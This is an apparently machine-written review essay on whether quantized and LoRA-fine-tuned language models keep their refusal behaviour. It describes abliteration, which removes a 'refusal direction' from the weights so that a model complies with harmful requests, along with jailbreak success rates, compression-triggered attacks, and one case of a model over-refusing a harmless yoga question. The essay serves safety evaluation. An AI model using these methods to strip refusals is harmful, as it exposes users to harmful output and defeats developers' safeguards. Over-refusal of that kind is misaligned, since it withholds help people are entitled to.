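# Does low-precision and parameter-efficient fine-tuning preserve a language model's safety behaviour?

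## Number formats, adapters and the safety behaviour at stake

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which number in the billions even for a small model. Developers usually train and store these weights in bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, so that the model fits on a laptop or a phone. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adapts a model to a new task by training a small set of added parameters while the original weights stay fixed. Both methods save a great deal of memory and money, but they also change what the model computes.

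*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) starts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights, stored in a 16-bit file of about 15 GiB. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model needs a little over 4 GiB.

Safety tests mostly use a model's original 16-bit version. They measure whether the model refuses to help with a crime, whether it still answers harmless questions, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. But the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command, as Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. People check that the copy is still capable, but they tend to assume it still refuses the same requests. The audits that have tested this assumption disagree.

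### Rounding weights to a few bits

To quantize a weight matrix, a tool cuts it into groups of neighbouring weights, often 32, 64 or 128 of them, and gives each group its own evenly spaced grid. With $b$ bits the grid has $2^b$ values, and so $2^b - 1$ steps from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. The length of one step is the step size $s$, and each weight $w$ moves to the nearest grid value $Q(w)$:

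$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad Q(w) = w_{\min} + s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{s}\right)$$

Take a group whose weights run from -0.08 to 0.07. At 4 bits there are 15 steps, so $s$ = 0.15/15 = 0.01. A weight of 0.0234 lies 10.34 steps above the bottom of the range. It goes to step 10, and the file holds it as 0.02. The rounding error, $E = Q(W) - W$, is -0.0034 for this weight. At 8 bits there are 255 steps, $s$ falls to about 0.0006, and the same weight becomes 0.0235. (bf16 is a grid too, only a finer one: near 0.0234 its neighbouring values lie about 0.00012 apart.)

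Kurt gives the usual approximation for the error across many weights, which treats it as equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero. Its mean is then about zero and its variance is $s^2/12$, and each extra bit cuts that variance by roughly a factor of four. The typical error is about 0.29 steps, or 0.003 in the 4-bit example. If the 64 weights of such a group follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is around 0.03, so 4-bit rounding moves a typical weight by about a tenth of its own size. At 8 bits the figure is about half a percent.

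Grouping matters because one large weight widens the grid step for every weight in its group. If one weight in the example were 0.55, the range would grow to 0.63 and the 4-bit step to 0.042, and 0.0234 would be rounded to 0.004. Small groups limit this error to fewer weights but take more space, since every group needs its own scale and often an offset (the $s$ and $w_{\min}$ above). With groups of 64 and 16 bits each for scale and offset, the overhead is 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model takes 4.5 bits per weight, or 5 with groups of 32.

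### Formats, and the tools that fill them

INT8 and INT4 are the evenly spaced grids just described, with 256 and 16 values. A floating-point format uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its values are closer together near zero and further apart away from it. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and MXFP4 is a 4-bit one in which every 32 weights share a scale. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4, which has 16 values placed at the quantiles of a normal distribution. Trained weights roughly follow that distribution, so each value represents about the same share of the weights.

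GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. Its older quantization formats use blocks of 32 weights. The newer "K-quants" use super-blocks of 256 weights with smaller blocks inside, and they also quantize the scales. In the name Q4_K_M, the 4 stands for the nominal bits per weight, the K for this family and the M for the medium-sized variant. *Llamas on the Web* (2026), a paper on running such files in a browser, remarks that nobody explicitly set out the design decisions behind the K-quants.

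| Format | Values available to a weight | Scales | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 (as Q8_0) | 256, evenly spaced | 16-bit scale per 32 weights | 8.5 |
| FP8 | 8-bit floats, denser near zero | depends on the tool | about 8 |
| INT4, groups of 64 | 16, evenly spaced | 16-bit scale and offset per 64 weights | 4.5 |
| NF4 | 16, at normal quantiles | 8-bit scale per 64 weights, plus a small second level | about 4.13 |
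| MXFP4 | 4-bit floats, denser near zero | 8-bit scale per 32 weights | 4.25 |
| Q4_K_M | mostly 16, evenly spaced | two levels, in super-blocks of 256 | about 4.5 by Kurt's figure, 5.0 in Kaya's files |

The two figures for Q4_K_M probably differ because the format keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, and these parts make up a larger share of a small model.

A number format fixes the grid of values that weights can take, but tools differ in how they choose a value for each weight. Round-to-nearest moves each weight separately to the nearest grid value, without using any sample text. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2023) published as *OPTQ*, runs sample text through the model and tries to preserve each layer's output on that text. It rounds the weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns after each step to offset the rounding error, so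 a weight can end up at a grid value that is not the nearest to its original value.

AWQ also uses sample text, but only to find the input channels with large activations (the values the network computes as it processes text). It multiplies the weights of those channels by a factor before rounding and divides by the same factor afterwards. The step size of the group hardly changes, so the error on those channels shrinks by about that factor. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, tested this on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, at 3 bits. Plain rounding raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.86 to 23.54. Doubling the weights in the top 1% of channels before rounding limited it to 11.92. Quadrupling them gave a slightly worse result (12.36) because the larger factor began to increase the step size for the other weights.

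Both methods minimise the error in a layer's output on sample inputs, as the side-by-side account in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) makes plain. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of web text as the sample. Neither objective contains a term for refusals. (The quantization literature calls such a sample "calibration data", which has nothing to do with calibration in the sense of well-judged confidence.)

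Two files can therefore have the same format and size but contain different errors. Kaya's AWQ and GPTQ copies use the same 4-bit, group-of-64 layout as the round-to-nearest copy. The useful unit is the build, meaning one quantized copy made by one tool with one setting, because "the 4-bit version" of a model could refer to several different copies.

All these tools perform post-training quantization (PTQ), which compresses a model after training and takes minutes or hours. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training so that the model can learn weights that rounding does little harm to. Rounding has no useful gradient, so QAT needs an approximate one, and it uses far more compute than PTQ. Most 4-bit builds quantize only the weights and compute with 16-bit activations. The common 8-bit alternative rounds both weights and activations, which adds a source of error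 that depends on the input.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Full fine-tuning may change every weight of a model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the weights and learn only a correction of restricted form. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$, the adapted layer is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the correction counts. $A$ starts out random and $B$ at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

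A 4096 by 4096 layer has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 LoRA trains 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers for that layer, or 0.8% as many, and a rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192. Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tune of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting two of the attention matrices at rank 4.

Although LoRA trains only these small percentages of the parameters, merging the adapter changes practically every entry of $W$, because the product $BA$ is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix. LoRA restricts the number of independent directions in which the layer can change. The size of the change depends on the learning rate, $\alpha$ and the length of training.

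QLoRA, introduced by Dettmers and colleagues, applies LoRA to a quantized base model. It stores the frozen weights in NF4, converts them back to bf16 each time a layer needs them, and passes gradients through them to adapters kept in bf16. The layer computes with $Q(W) + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. This reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB, little enough to fit on one professional graphics card. Matching full fine-tuning required adapters on every linear layer, and the rank mattered little. Because the adapter is trained with the rounding error present, it can in principle compensate for some of that error.

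### How developers train refusal, and how researchers measure it

A model that has only learned to predict text from the web will answer most harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example replies, including refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) uses the simplest version, a set of harmful questions each paired with a refusal. Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank replies, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply in each pair relative to the other. The change that any of these training stages makes to the weights is that stage's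 fine-tuning delta.

Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Attack success rate is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts with which it complies. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around refusal. Usage varies, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses "attack success rate" only when there is an attack and calls the rate without an attack a "harmfulness rate". Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, which *XSTest* (2023) measures with safe prompts. Refusal rate alone can mislead, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly.

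The simplest way to label the replies is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses this method but adds a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, because a reply without such a phrase can still be harmless or incoherent. Most studies now use a language model as judge.

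It is unclear how far such judges can be trusted. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, had a second judge relabel 11,470 items and found 89.9% agreement with the first, but two judges can make the same errors. Kaya compared a judge with his own blind labels on three small models and found agreement of 78%, 81% and 90%, with most errors in one direction. For one of the models, each reply was started with a few compliant words written in advance. The judge found harm in 21.1% of that model's replies, while the human labels found it in 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply. A judge that undercounts harm equally in a model and its compressed copy would distort the comparison less than these figures suggest, but nothing guarantees that the undercounting is equal.

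Comparing a model with its copy also takes two numbers, shift and churn. Shift is the net change in a rate over the same prompts, and churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. In Kaya's tests, an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, changed the label on 9.6% of prompts, while the rate of harmful replies changed by 0.7 percentage points. A study that counts changed labels could report this result as instability, while a study that compares rates could report no effect.

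Refusal is the best-studied safety behaviour, but fine-tuning could also affect calibration, social bias and truthfulness. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Social bias and truthfulness have their own benchmarks.

### First tokens and the refusal direction

Refusal depends partly on the first few tokens of the reply. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but this rate fell to 2.1% when its reply was forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could therefore already complete a refusal once one was started. Along harmful replies, the two versions' token predictions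 differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. As more harmful tokens were written into the start of the reply, the share of harmful continuations from safety-trained models rose from almost none to more than half.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals do not write replies that begin to help with a crime and then stop. In RLHF the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. Two later papers attribute the problem to the gradients. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), early tokens receive stronger updates because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a self-reinforcing version of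 the effect, in which the gradient stays small wherever the first updates leave late predictions close to the base model's, so later updates barely change them either. The accounts are compatible, and the data must matter at least somewhat, because Qi and colleagues made models more robust to several attacks by training them on replies that start harmful and turn into refusals.

If the first token largely determines whether a model refuses, then the margin at that token matters too. The margin is the refusing token's lead over the compliant one in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. A decoder that always picks the top token will switch from "I" to "Sure" once a change in the weights reverses this lead, and a small change can do that if the margin is small.

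Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, fit this picture less well. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that affirmative openers such as "Okay" become the top-ranked tokens in the deep layers whether the model goes on to refuse or to comply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites work on poorly aligned reasoning models in which the internal signs of refusal stayed strong through most of the thinking and dropped sharply just before the answer. The point where refusal is most easily lost may have moved to the end of the reasoning. Most experiments on quantization and refusal use models that don't write a chain of thought.

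The other part of the answer concerns the activations. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and recorded the activations after the end of the instruction. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one at every layer and picked the difference vector that worked best on held-out prompts. This is the refusal direction. Writing $\hat{r}$ for the vector scaled to length one, they removed it from every activation $x$:

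$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

The models then stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the vector instead made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The same removal can be made permanent by editing the weights, which produces what people call an "abliterated" model. Each matrix $W$ that writes into the model's running activations becomes $W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$, a rank-one change. A rank-1 LoRA can represent this edit exactly in any matrix it adapts, so a small parameter count is not enough to protect refusal.

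The claim that a single direction governs refusal now looks too strong, though that direction is still useful for controlling the behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical). Yet whichever direction they pushed the model along, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose in nearly the same proportion. When they removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined some 30 to 50% of the unanswerable or incomplete requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request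 as harmful while complying with it.

### Three operations under one question

"Low-precision and parameter-efficient fine-tuning" runs together three operations that do different things to the weights.

Compressing a finished model turns $W$ into $W + E$ without training, and the error $E$ depends on the number grid and the compression tool. Updating only a few parameters turns $W$ into $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ without rounding, and the change depends on the training data. Training on low-precision weights, as in QLoRA, produces $Q(W) + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where the adapter is trained with the rounding error present. QAT also belongs in this third group because it trains the weights to suit the rounding.

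Evidence on one of these does not settle another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, note that LoRA can erode a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. This effect comes from training and does not depend on rounding the weights. Similarly, an audit in which a 4-bit model refuses less than its original does not show how QLoRA affects refusals, because the adapter might repair the loss or deepen it. The purpose of the LoRA training also matters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against confusing their use of LoRA, which teaches refusals to a reasoning model that lacks them, with using LoRA to teach a new task to a model that is already safe.

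## The case that ordinary compression leaves safety intact

Some researchers think the worry about the safety of compressed models is mostly misplaced. If a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, a standard 8-bit or 4-bit copy should refuse them about as often as the original. They attribute the alarming results to models that refused poorly to begin with, or to compression so severe that it damages everything the model does. Their claim covers only ordinary tools, not attacks in which someone prepares a model to turn harmful once a user quantizes it.

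### Nine models, three precisions, six temperatures

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) report the largest experiment on this side. They tested nine chat models from six families, running each at FP16 (a 16-bit format), as a GPTQ build at INT8 and as an AWQ build at INT4, at six temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the top-ranked token, and at 1.0 it samples from its own probabilities. The experiment covered 161 of the 162 possible configurations and produced about 322,000 responses, about 2,000 per configuration. A panel of six judge models labelled the responses.

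At INT4, attack success stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear failure was SmolLM3-3B, a small open model with the weakest safety of the nine at full precision. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. That 17.5-point rise adds less than two points to the nine-model average, so a reader who saw only the average would miss it.

Prasad and Pal conclude that INT4 and INT8 are reasonable choices for strongly aligned models. The data fit that conclusion, but a single bad case can't show that weak alignment caused the failure. In another audit, a weaker model's safety behaviour changed fairly little under AWQ. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 56.7% of harmful requests at full precision and 60.2% as an AWQ build. With 450 prompts, that difference could be chance.

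Prasad and Pal attribute the larger risk to sampling. Their measure of decision instability (DFR) is how often the safety verdict on a prompt changes from one sample to another. It reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0 among the vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed only modestly.

Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose a model complies with probability $p$ each time it sees a harmful prompt. Over $n$ independent tries, the chance of getting at least one refusal and at least one harmful reply is

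$$1 - (1-p)^n - p^n$$

If every answer independently has a probability of $p$ = 0.07 of being harmful, the average attack success rate is 7%, but a user who presses "regenerate" nine times would get at least one harmful answer to about 52% of the prompts. That is a good argument for reporting repeated samples, as Prasad and Pal recommend.

It is a weaker argument for ranking temperature above precision, because the 53.0% is a form of churn, the INT4 result is a shift in a rate, and churn is usually the larger number. The worst change in average attack success that they single out is SmolLM3-3B's, which was caused by quantization.

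*The Instability of Safety* (2025) shows a similar effect of temperature. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with flipped verdicts rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0. Across the paper's four models, compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, possibly because the replies had become too incoherent to be helpful.

Prasad and Pal also tested whether the risks from rounding and high temperature compound. Their Compound Degradation Index ranged from -0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly sub-additive, meaning that the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. For example, if rounding alone raised attack success by 4 points and temperature alone by 6, both together would raise it by less than 10. So a model that passes safety tests at 4 bits and at high temperature separately will probably also pass when the two are combined. The effect is sub-additive partly because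 raising the temperature cannot add failures on a prompt where the rounded model already complies every time.

### Weak models and extreme settings

The audit by Agnihotri and colleagues illustrates the claim that alarming safety results come from models damaged by compression. At plain INT4, Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of the harmful requests, 21 points more than at full precision, but its score on a coding test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. When asked for an insult, it kept repeating itself about "insinuating". A check for repeated three-word sequences marked 42% of its replies to the harmful prompts as incoherent, compared with 3% at full precision.

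These two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 19.6% of the replies were rated "fulfilled" by the judge but incoherent by the repetition check. Nearly the whole rise could come from incoherent replies that the judge misclassified as compliance.

The 4-billion-weight model in the same family did better. It fulfilled 14.7% of harmful requests at full precision, 13.3% at INT8, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% at plain INT4. With 300 prompts per setting, even the rise to 19.0% could be due to chance. But at plain INT4 its compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is less likely to be chance, while its score for following explicit instructions fell by only a point. Agnihotri and colleagues think morally grey requests are more sensitive to rounding than flagrantly harmful ones. If so, a benchmark of flagrantly harmful requests would understate the loss of safety.

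The idea that quantization starts to harm safety below 4 bits goes back to Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed three models with 13 billion weights each, using GPTQ and AWQ at 8, 4 and 3 bits, and scored them on eight dimensions: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness. The 8-bit copies scored almost the same as the originals. At 4 bits the models kept their trustworthiness and sometimes improved in ethics and fairness, but at 3 bits scores on several dimensions dropped sharply. Pruning half the weights (setting them to zero) did much more harm than quantizing to a comparable size.

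None of the eight dimensions directly measures refusal of harmful requests. Hong and colleagues recorded a "refusal" whenever a reply fell outside the expected set of answers. They counted it as safe for privacy, as a negative answer for fairness and as an error for adversarial robustness. A compressed model that only stopped following the answer format could therefore score higher on privacy. Their 3-bit result is also awkward for the view they helped to found. Trust scores fell while general knowledge held up, so a quality check would have passed those models.

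### The safety basin

Why should 4 bits be safe and 3 bits not? Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, offer a possible reason. They took four chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights, added random changes of growing size, and measured attack success on 80 harmful prompts by searching for refusal phrases. For layer $i$ with weights $\theta_i$ and a random direction $d_i$, the changed weights were

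$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \alpha \, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert} \, \lVert \theta_i \rVert$$

so $\alpha$ is the size of the change relative to the layer's own weights. Attack success stayed flat around the original model and then jumped, almost like a step, once $\alpha$ passed some limit. Ability declined gradually instead. They call the flat region a safety basin. It differed in width between models and was wider in larger ones, and past $\alpha$ = 0.5 the models were completely broken.

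Rounding error can be put on the same scale. As a fraction of a typical weight, it gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.005 at 8 bits, 0.1 at 4 bits, 0.19 at 3 bits and 0.45 at 2 bits. An 8-bit copy is therefore very close to the original weights, a 4-bit copy is around a fifth of the way to the point where the models break, and a 2-bit copy is roughly at that point. This agrees well with results from 8-bit builds, including Kaya's, whose rates of harmful replies changed by little more than a percentage point.

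The argument works only if rounding error acts like a random change to the weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random change has only about one part in 90,000 of its length along any direction chosen in advance, so it barely moves the weights along the directions that matter most for refusal. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* finds that larger models tolerate random changes better, but that performance drops steeply along the worst-case directions regardless of model size.

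*AsFT* describes the basin as narrow. It defines an alignment direction as the weight difference between an aligned model and an unaligned one, and reports that moving the weights along this direction preserves safety, while moving them at right angles to it rapidly destroys safety. Yet a random change is also almost entirely at right angles to that direction, and Peng and colleagues found small random changes harmless, so the damage probably comes from particular directions that fine-tuning tends to take. Tests with random noise are therefore weak evidence of how a model fares when the change to its weights has structure.

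### Evidence from inside the models

If quantization preserves refusal, it should also preserve the internal mechanism behind it. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the method of Arditi and colleagues to compute the refusal direction for each compressed copy, then compared it with the original. With LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, and with AWQ, the cosine similarity was between 0.990 and 0.996, an angle of 5 to 8 degrees. In pruned copies, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. The best direction in the quantized copies also came from the same layer and token position as in the original models. Removing it still made the quantized Llama 2 copies comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

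Chhabra and Khalili think this explains why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones. Their finding about the direction looks solid for these two models. The inference from it to safety behaviour is less secure, because they reported attack success only for the original and pruned models. Even among the pruned models, similarity predicts attack success poorly. Attacks with an adversarial suffix succeeded 4% of the time against one pruned Llama 3 with a similarity of 0.73, but 13% of the time against another with a similarity of 0.90.

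The paper gives the compression rate of every method as 50%, which for a 16-bit model would mean 8 bits per weight. If that is also true of its AWQ copies, the test didn't cover 4-bit compression.

A newer protocol does cover 4 bits. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, measured whether a model distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones before it writes anything. They read the activations at the last token before the reply with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates the words that an intermediate activation makes available for later output. At each layer they took the top 100 words and counted those on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality. Summed over the layers, this gives a score $T$ for each prompt, and danger recognition is the probability

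$$P\left[\,T(\text{dangerous prompt}) > T(\text{harmless prompt})\,\right]$$

for a random pair. Chance is 0.5. The dangerous set had 313 prompts, and the 320 harmless ones contained alarming vocabulary, so that the words alone would not give the answer away. INT4 here means NF4. A separate grader scored the replies for harm.

| Model | Recognition, bf16 | Change at INT4 | Harmful replies, bf16 | INT8 | INT4 |
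|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.000 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | -0.006 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | -0.004 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | -0.041 | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.003 | 34.5% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, abliterated | 0.593 | +0.086 | 90.4% | 89.8% | 87.5% |

At INT8, recognition changed by 0.001 in five models and by 0.011 in the abliterated one. At INT4, the smallest ordinary model lost the most recognition, as the view predicts, but harmful replies increased in none of the six. Refusals of harmless prompts also stayed within about a point, so over-refusal doesn't explain the flat harm rates. Qwen3-1.7B, which failed at plain INT4 in the other audit, did not fail here with NF4. The two audits used different prompts and judges, but the choice of 4-bit method may well matter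 more than the bit count.

Prosvirnin and colleagues are themselves less reassured, and call growing compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models. They ran the same test with a list of 47 words that signal compliance, and at INT4 these words shifted towards the dangerous prompts in all three ordinary Qwen models, by 0.038 to 0.048. However, their harm rates don't show growing compliance, and they concede that this word list is the less reliable of the two because polite refusals use similar vocabulary. Gemma, for example, scores high on compliance words while refusing 96% of dangerous requests.

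### Lower attack success can have other causes

Most of the evidence for this case comes from judged replies, and the fifth row of the table shows that the judgments can be wrong. The model with extra safety training appears seven times as harmful as plain Qwen3-4B. Its developers had rewarded it for avoiding flat refusals, so it tells the user that the request is illegal and then suggests a safe alternative. The grader scored these long answers as harmful help, and a search for refusal phrases found no refusals. If rounding changes the style or length of a model's replies, comparing the model with its rounded copy will not cancel out this kind of error.

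"Kept or lowered attack success" also covers several different outcomes. A compressed copy may simply refuse more requests of every kind. In Kaya's tests, a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts about 10 percentage points less often, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. A copy may also have lost the ability to give a useful harmful answer. Or the attack may have been tuned to the original weights. Peng and colleagues found that slight random changes to a model made existing jailbreaks against it fail much more often, but an attacker could prepare new jailbreaks for the copy.

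The view makes three testable predictions. Compression should change safety behaviour less in strong models than in weak ones, standard builds at the same bit width should behave alike, and refusal should fail only where general ability also fails. Results for the Q4_K_M format are consistent with the view so far, since Kaya reports that no such build in Kadadekar's audit changed refusal by more than 3 points. The third prediction is the easiest to disprove, because a single ordinary 4-bit build of a capable model that keeps its quality but stops refusing would refute it.

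## The case that compression erodes refusal while quality holds

Kadadekar reports several 4-bit models that do as well as their originals on summaries and ordinary questions but refuse far fewer harmful requests. If these results hold up, a quality check is the wrong tool for approving a compressed model. Refusal is a narrow behaviour that depends on a few tokens of the reply, and quality scores average over everyday tasks that don't include the prompts that should trigger it. AWQ and GPTQ don't optimise for refusal either. Someone who controls the original weights can also prepare them so that harmful behaviour appears only after compression.

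### Nine hidden-danger rows

Kadadekar's audit tests the common shortcut of checking a compressed model's quality first and skipping or postponing the safety tests if the quality looks fine. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format. The six models have between 1.2 and 7.6 billion weights and belong to the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families. The formats are GGUF files ranging from 16 bits down to Q2_K (nominally 2 bits), plus five AWQ and six GPTQ copies at 4 bits.

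Each row has 468 safety prompts and 735 quality prompts, which cover tasks such as summarizing, coding and creative writing. BERTScore compares a reply with a reference answer by meaning, and ROUGE-L compares them by shared sequences of words. A third quality score measures coherence.

A "hidden-danger" row is one where quality has dropped by no more than 2 points (or has risen) while refusal has dropped by at least 10. A "near-hidden" row may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine rows meet the first definition and one meets the second:

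| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | -68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | -61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | -55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | -0.8 | -22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | -20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | -1.5 | -15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | -13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | -0.3 | -12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | -12.3 |
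| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | -2.1 | -11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies are in the table. Two of the other four, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality along with refusal, so a quality check would have caught them.

Llama-3.2-1B counts against the view that only weakly aligned models lose refusals when compressed. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which documents the same 51 rows in more detail, reports that the model refused 93.6% of the harmful prompts at full precision and 25.5% after GPTQ quantization.

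The GGUF files did much better at a similar size, with Q4_K_M using less than one extra bit per weight. When a language model judged the replies, Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points across the six models, while the largest change was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still doesn't clear Q4_K_M for every model, because one of the six copies failed the audit's deployment screen. *Technical Report 125 v3*, from the same project, identifies that copy as Phi-2 and names Q5_K_M as the lowest-precision GGUF format with no rejections.

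Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the formats of each model. All 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. BERTScore, for instance, correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same sign only $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%, of the time, so chance alone would give about 35 of the 36 pairings mixed signs. The result therefore doesn't show that the relationship truly reverses from one model family to the next. But a quality measure with no dependable relationship to refusal still can't replace a test of refusal.

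### Internal probes and a screen for refusal wording

Kadadekar also tried four measurements of the models' internals on the 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ copies, and none of them separated the dangerous copies from the harmless ones either.

The first measurement was the spread of probability over the first token of the reply. *Technical Report 146* notes that AWQ made the models less certain at that token and GPTQ made them more certain. Both methods still produced hidden-danger rows. The second was the refusal direction, which kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every quantized copy. It survived even in copies that had lost a large share of their refusals, so a preserved direction can't be sufficient for preserved refusal, though Chhabra and Khalili took it as a reason to expect it. The third measurement, the change in the model's confidence, was no more informative.

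For the fourth, Kadadekar picked out the 5% of neurons in each probed layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons absorbed 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, and that difference is very unlikely to be chance. But it was just as large in copies that still refused. (With only 11 quantized copies, all four tests could have missed a moderate relationship.)

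The wording of refusals was a better guide. A model usually opens its refusals with the same few phrases. In the copies that lost refusals, the commonest opening became rarer, one-off openings multiplied, and refusals grew longer. Kadadekar combined four such features into a Refusal Template Stability Index:

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the audit, and the weight $w_i$ is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals. With a cutoff of 0.10, 23 of the 45 compressed rows fell in a low-risk group and the other 22, including all ten in the table above, were selected for safety testing.

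That perfect score was measured on the same data used to set the weights and the cutoff. Kadadekar got the same result after refitting the weights 45 times, leaving out one row each time, but kept the features and the cutoff fixed. One feature alone, the rate of one-off openings, caught nine of the ten. The index also requires the model's replies to harmful prompts, and anyone who has collected those could have them judged instead of computing the index.

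### Rounding the key-value cache

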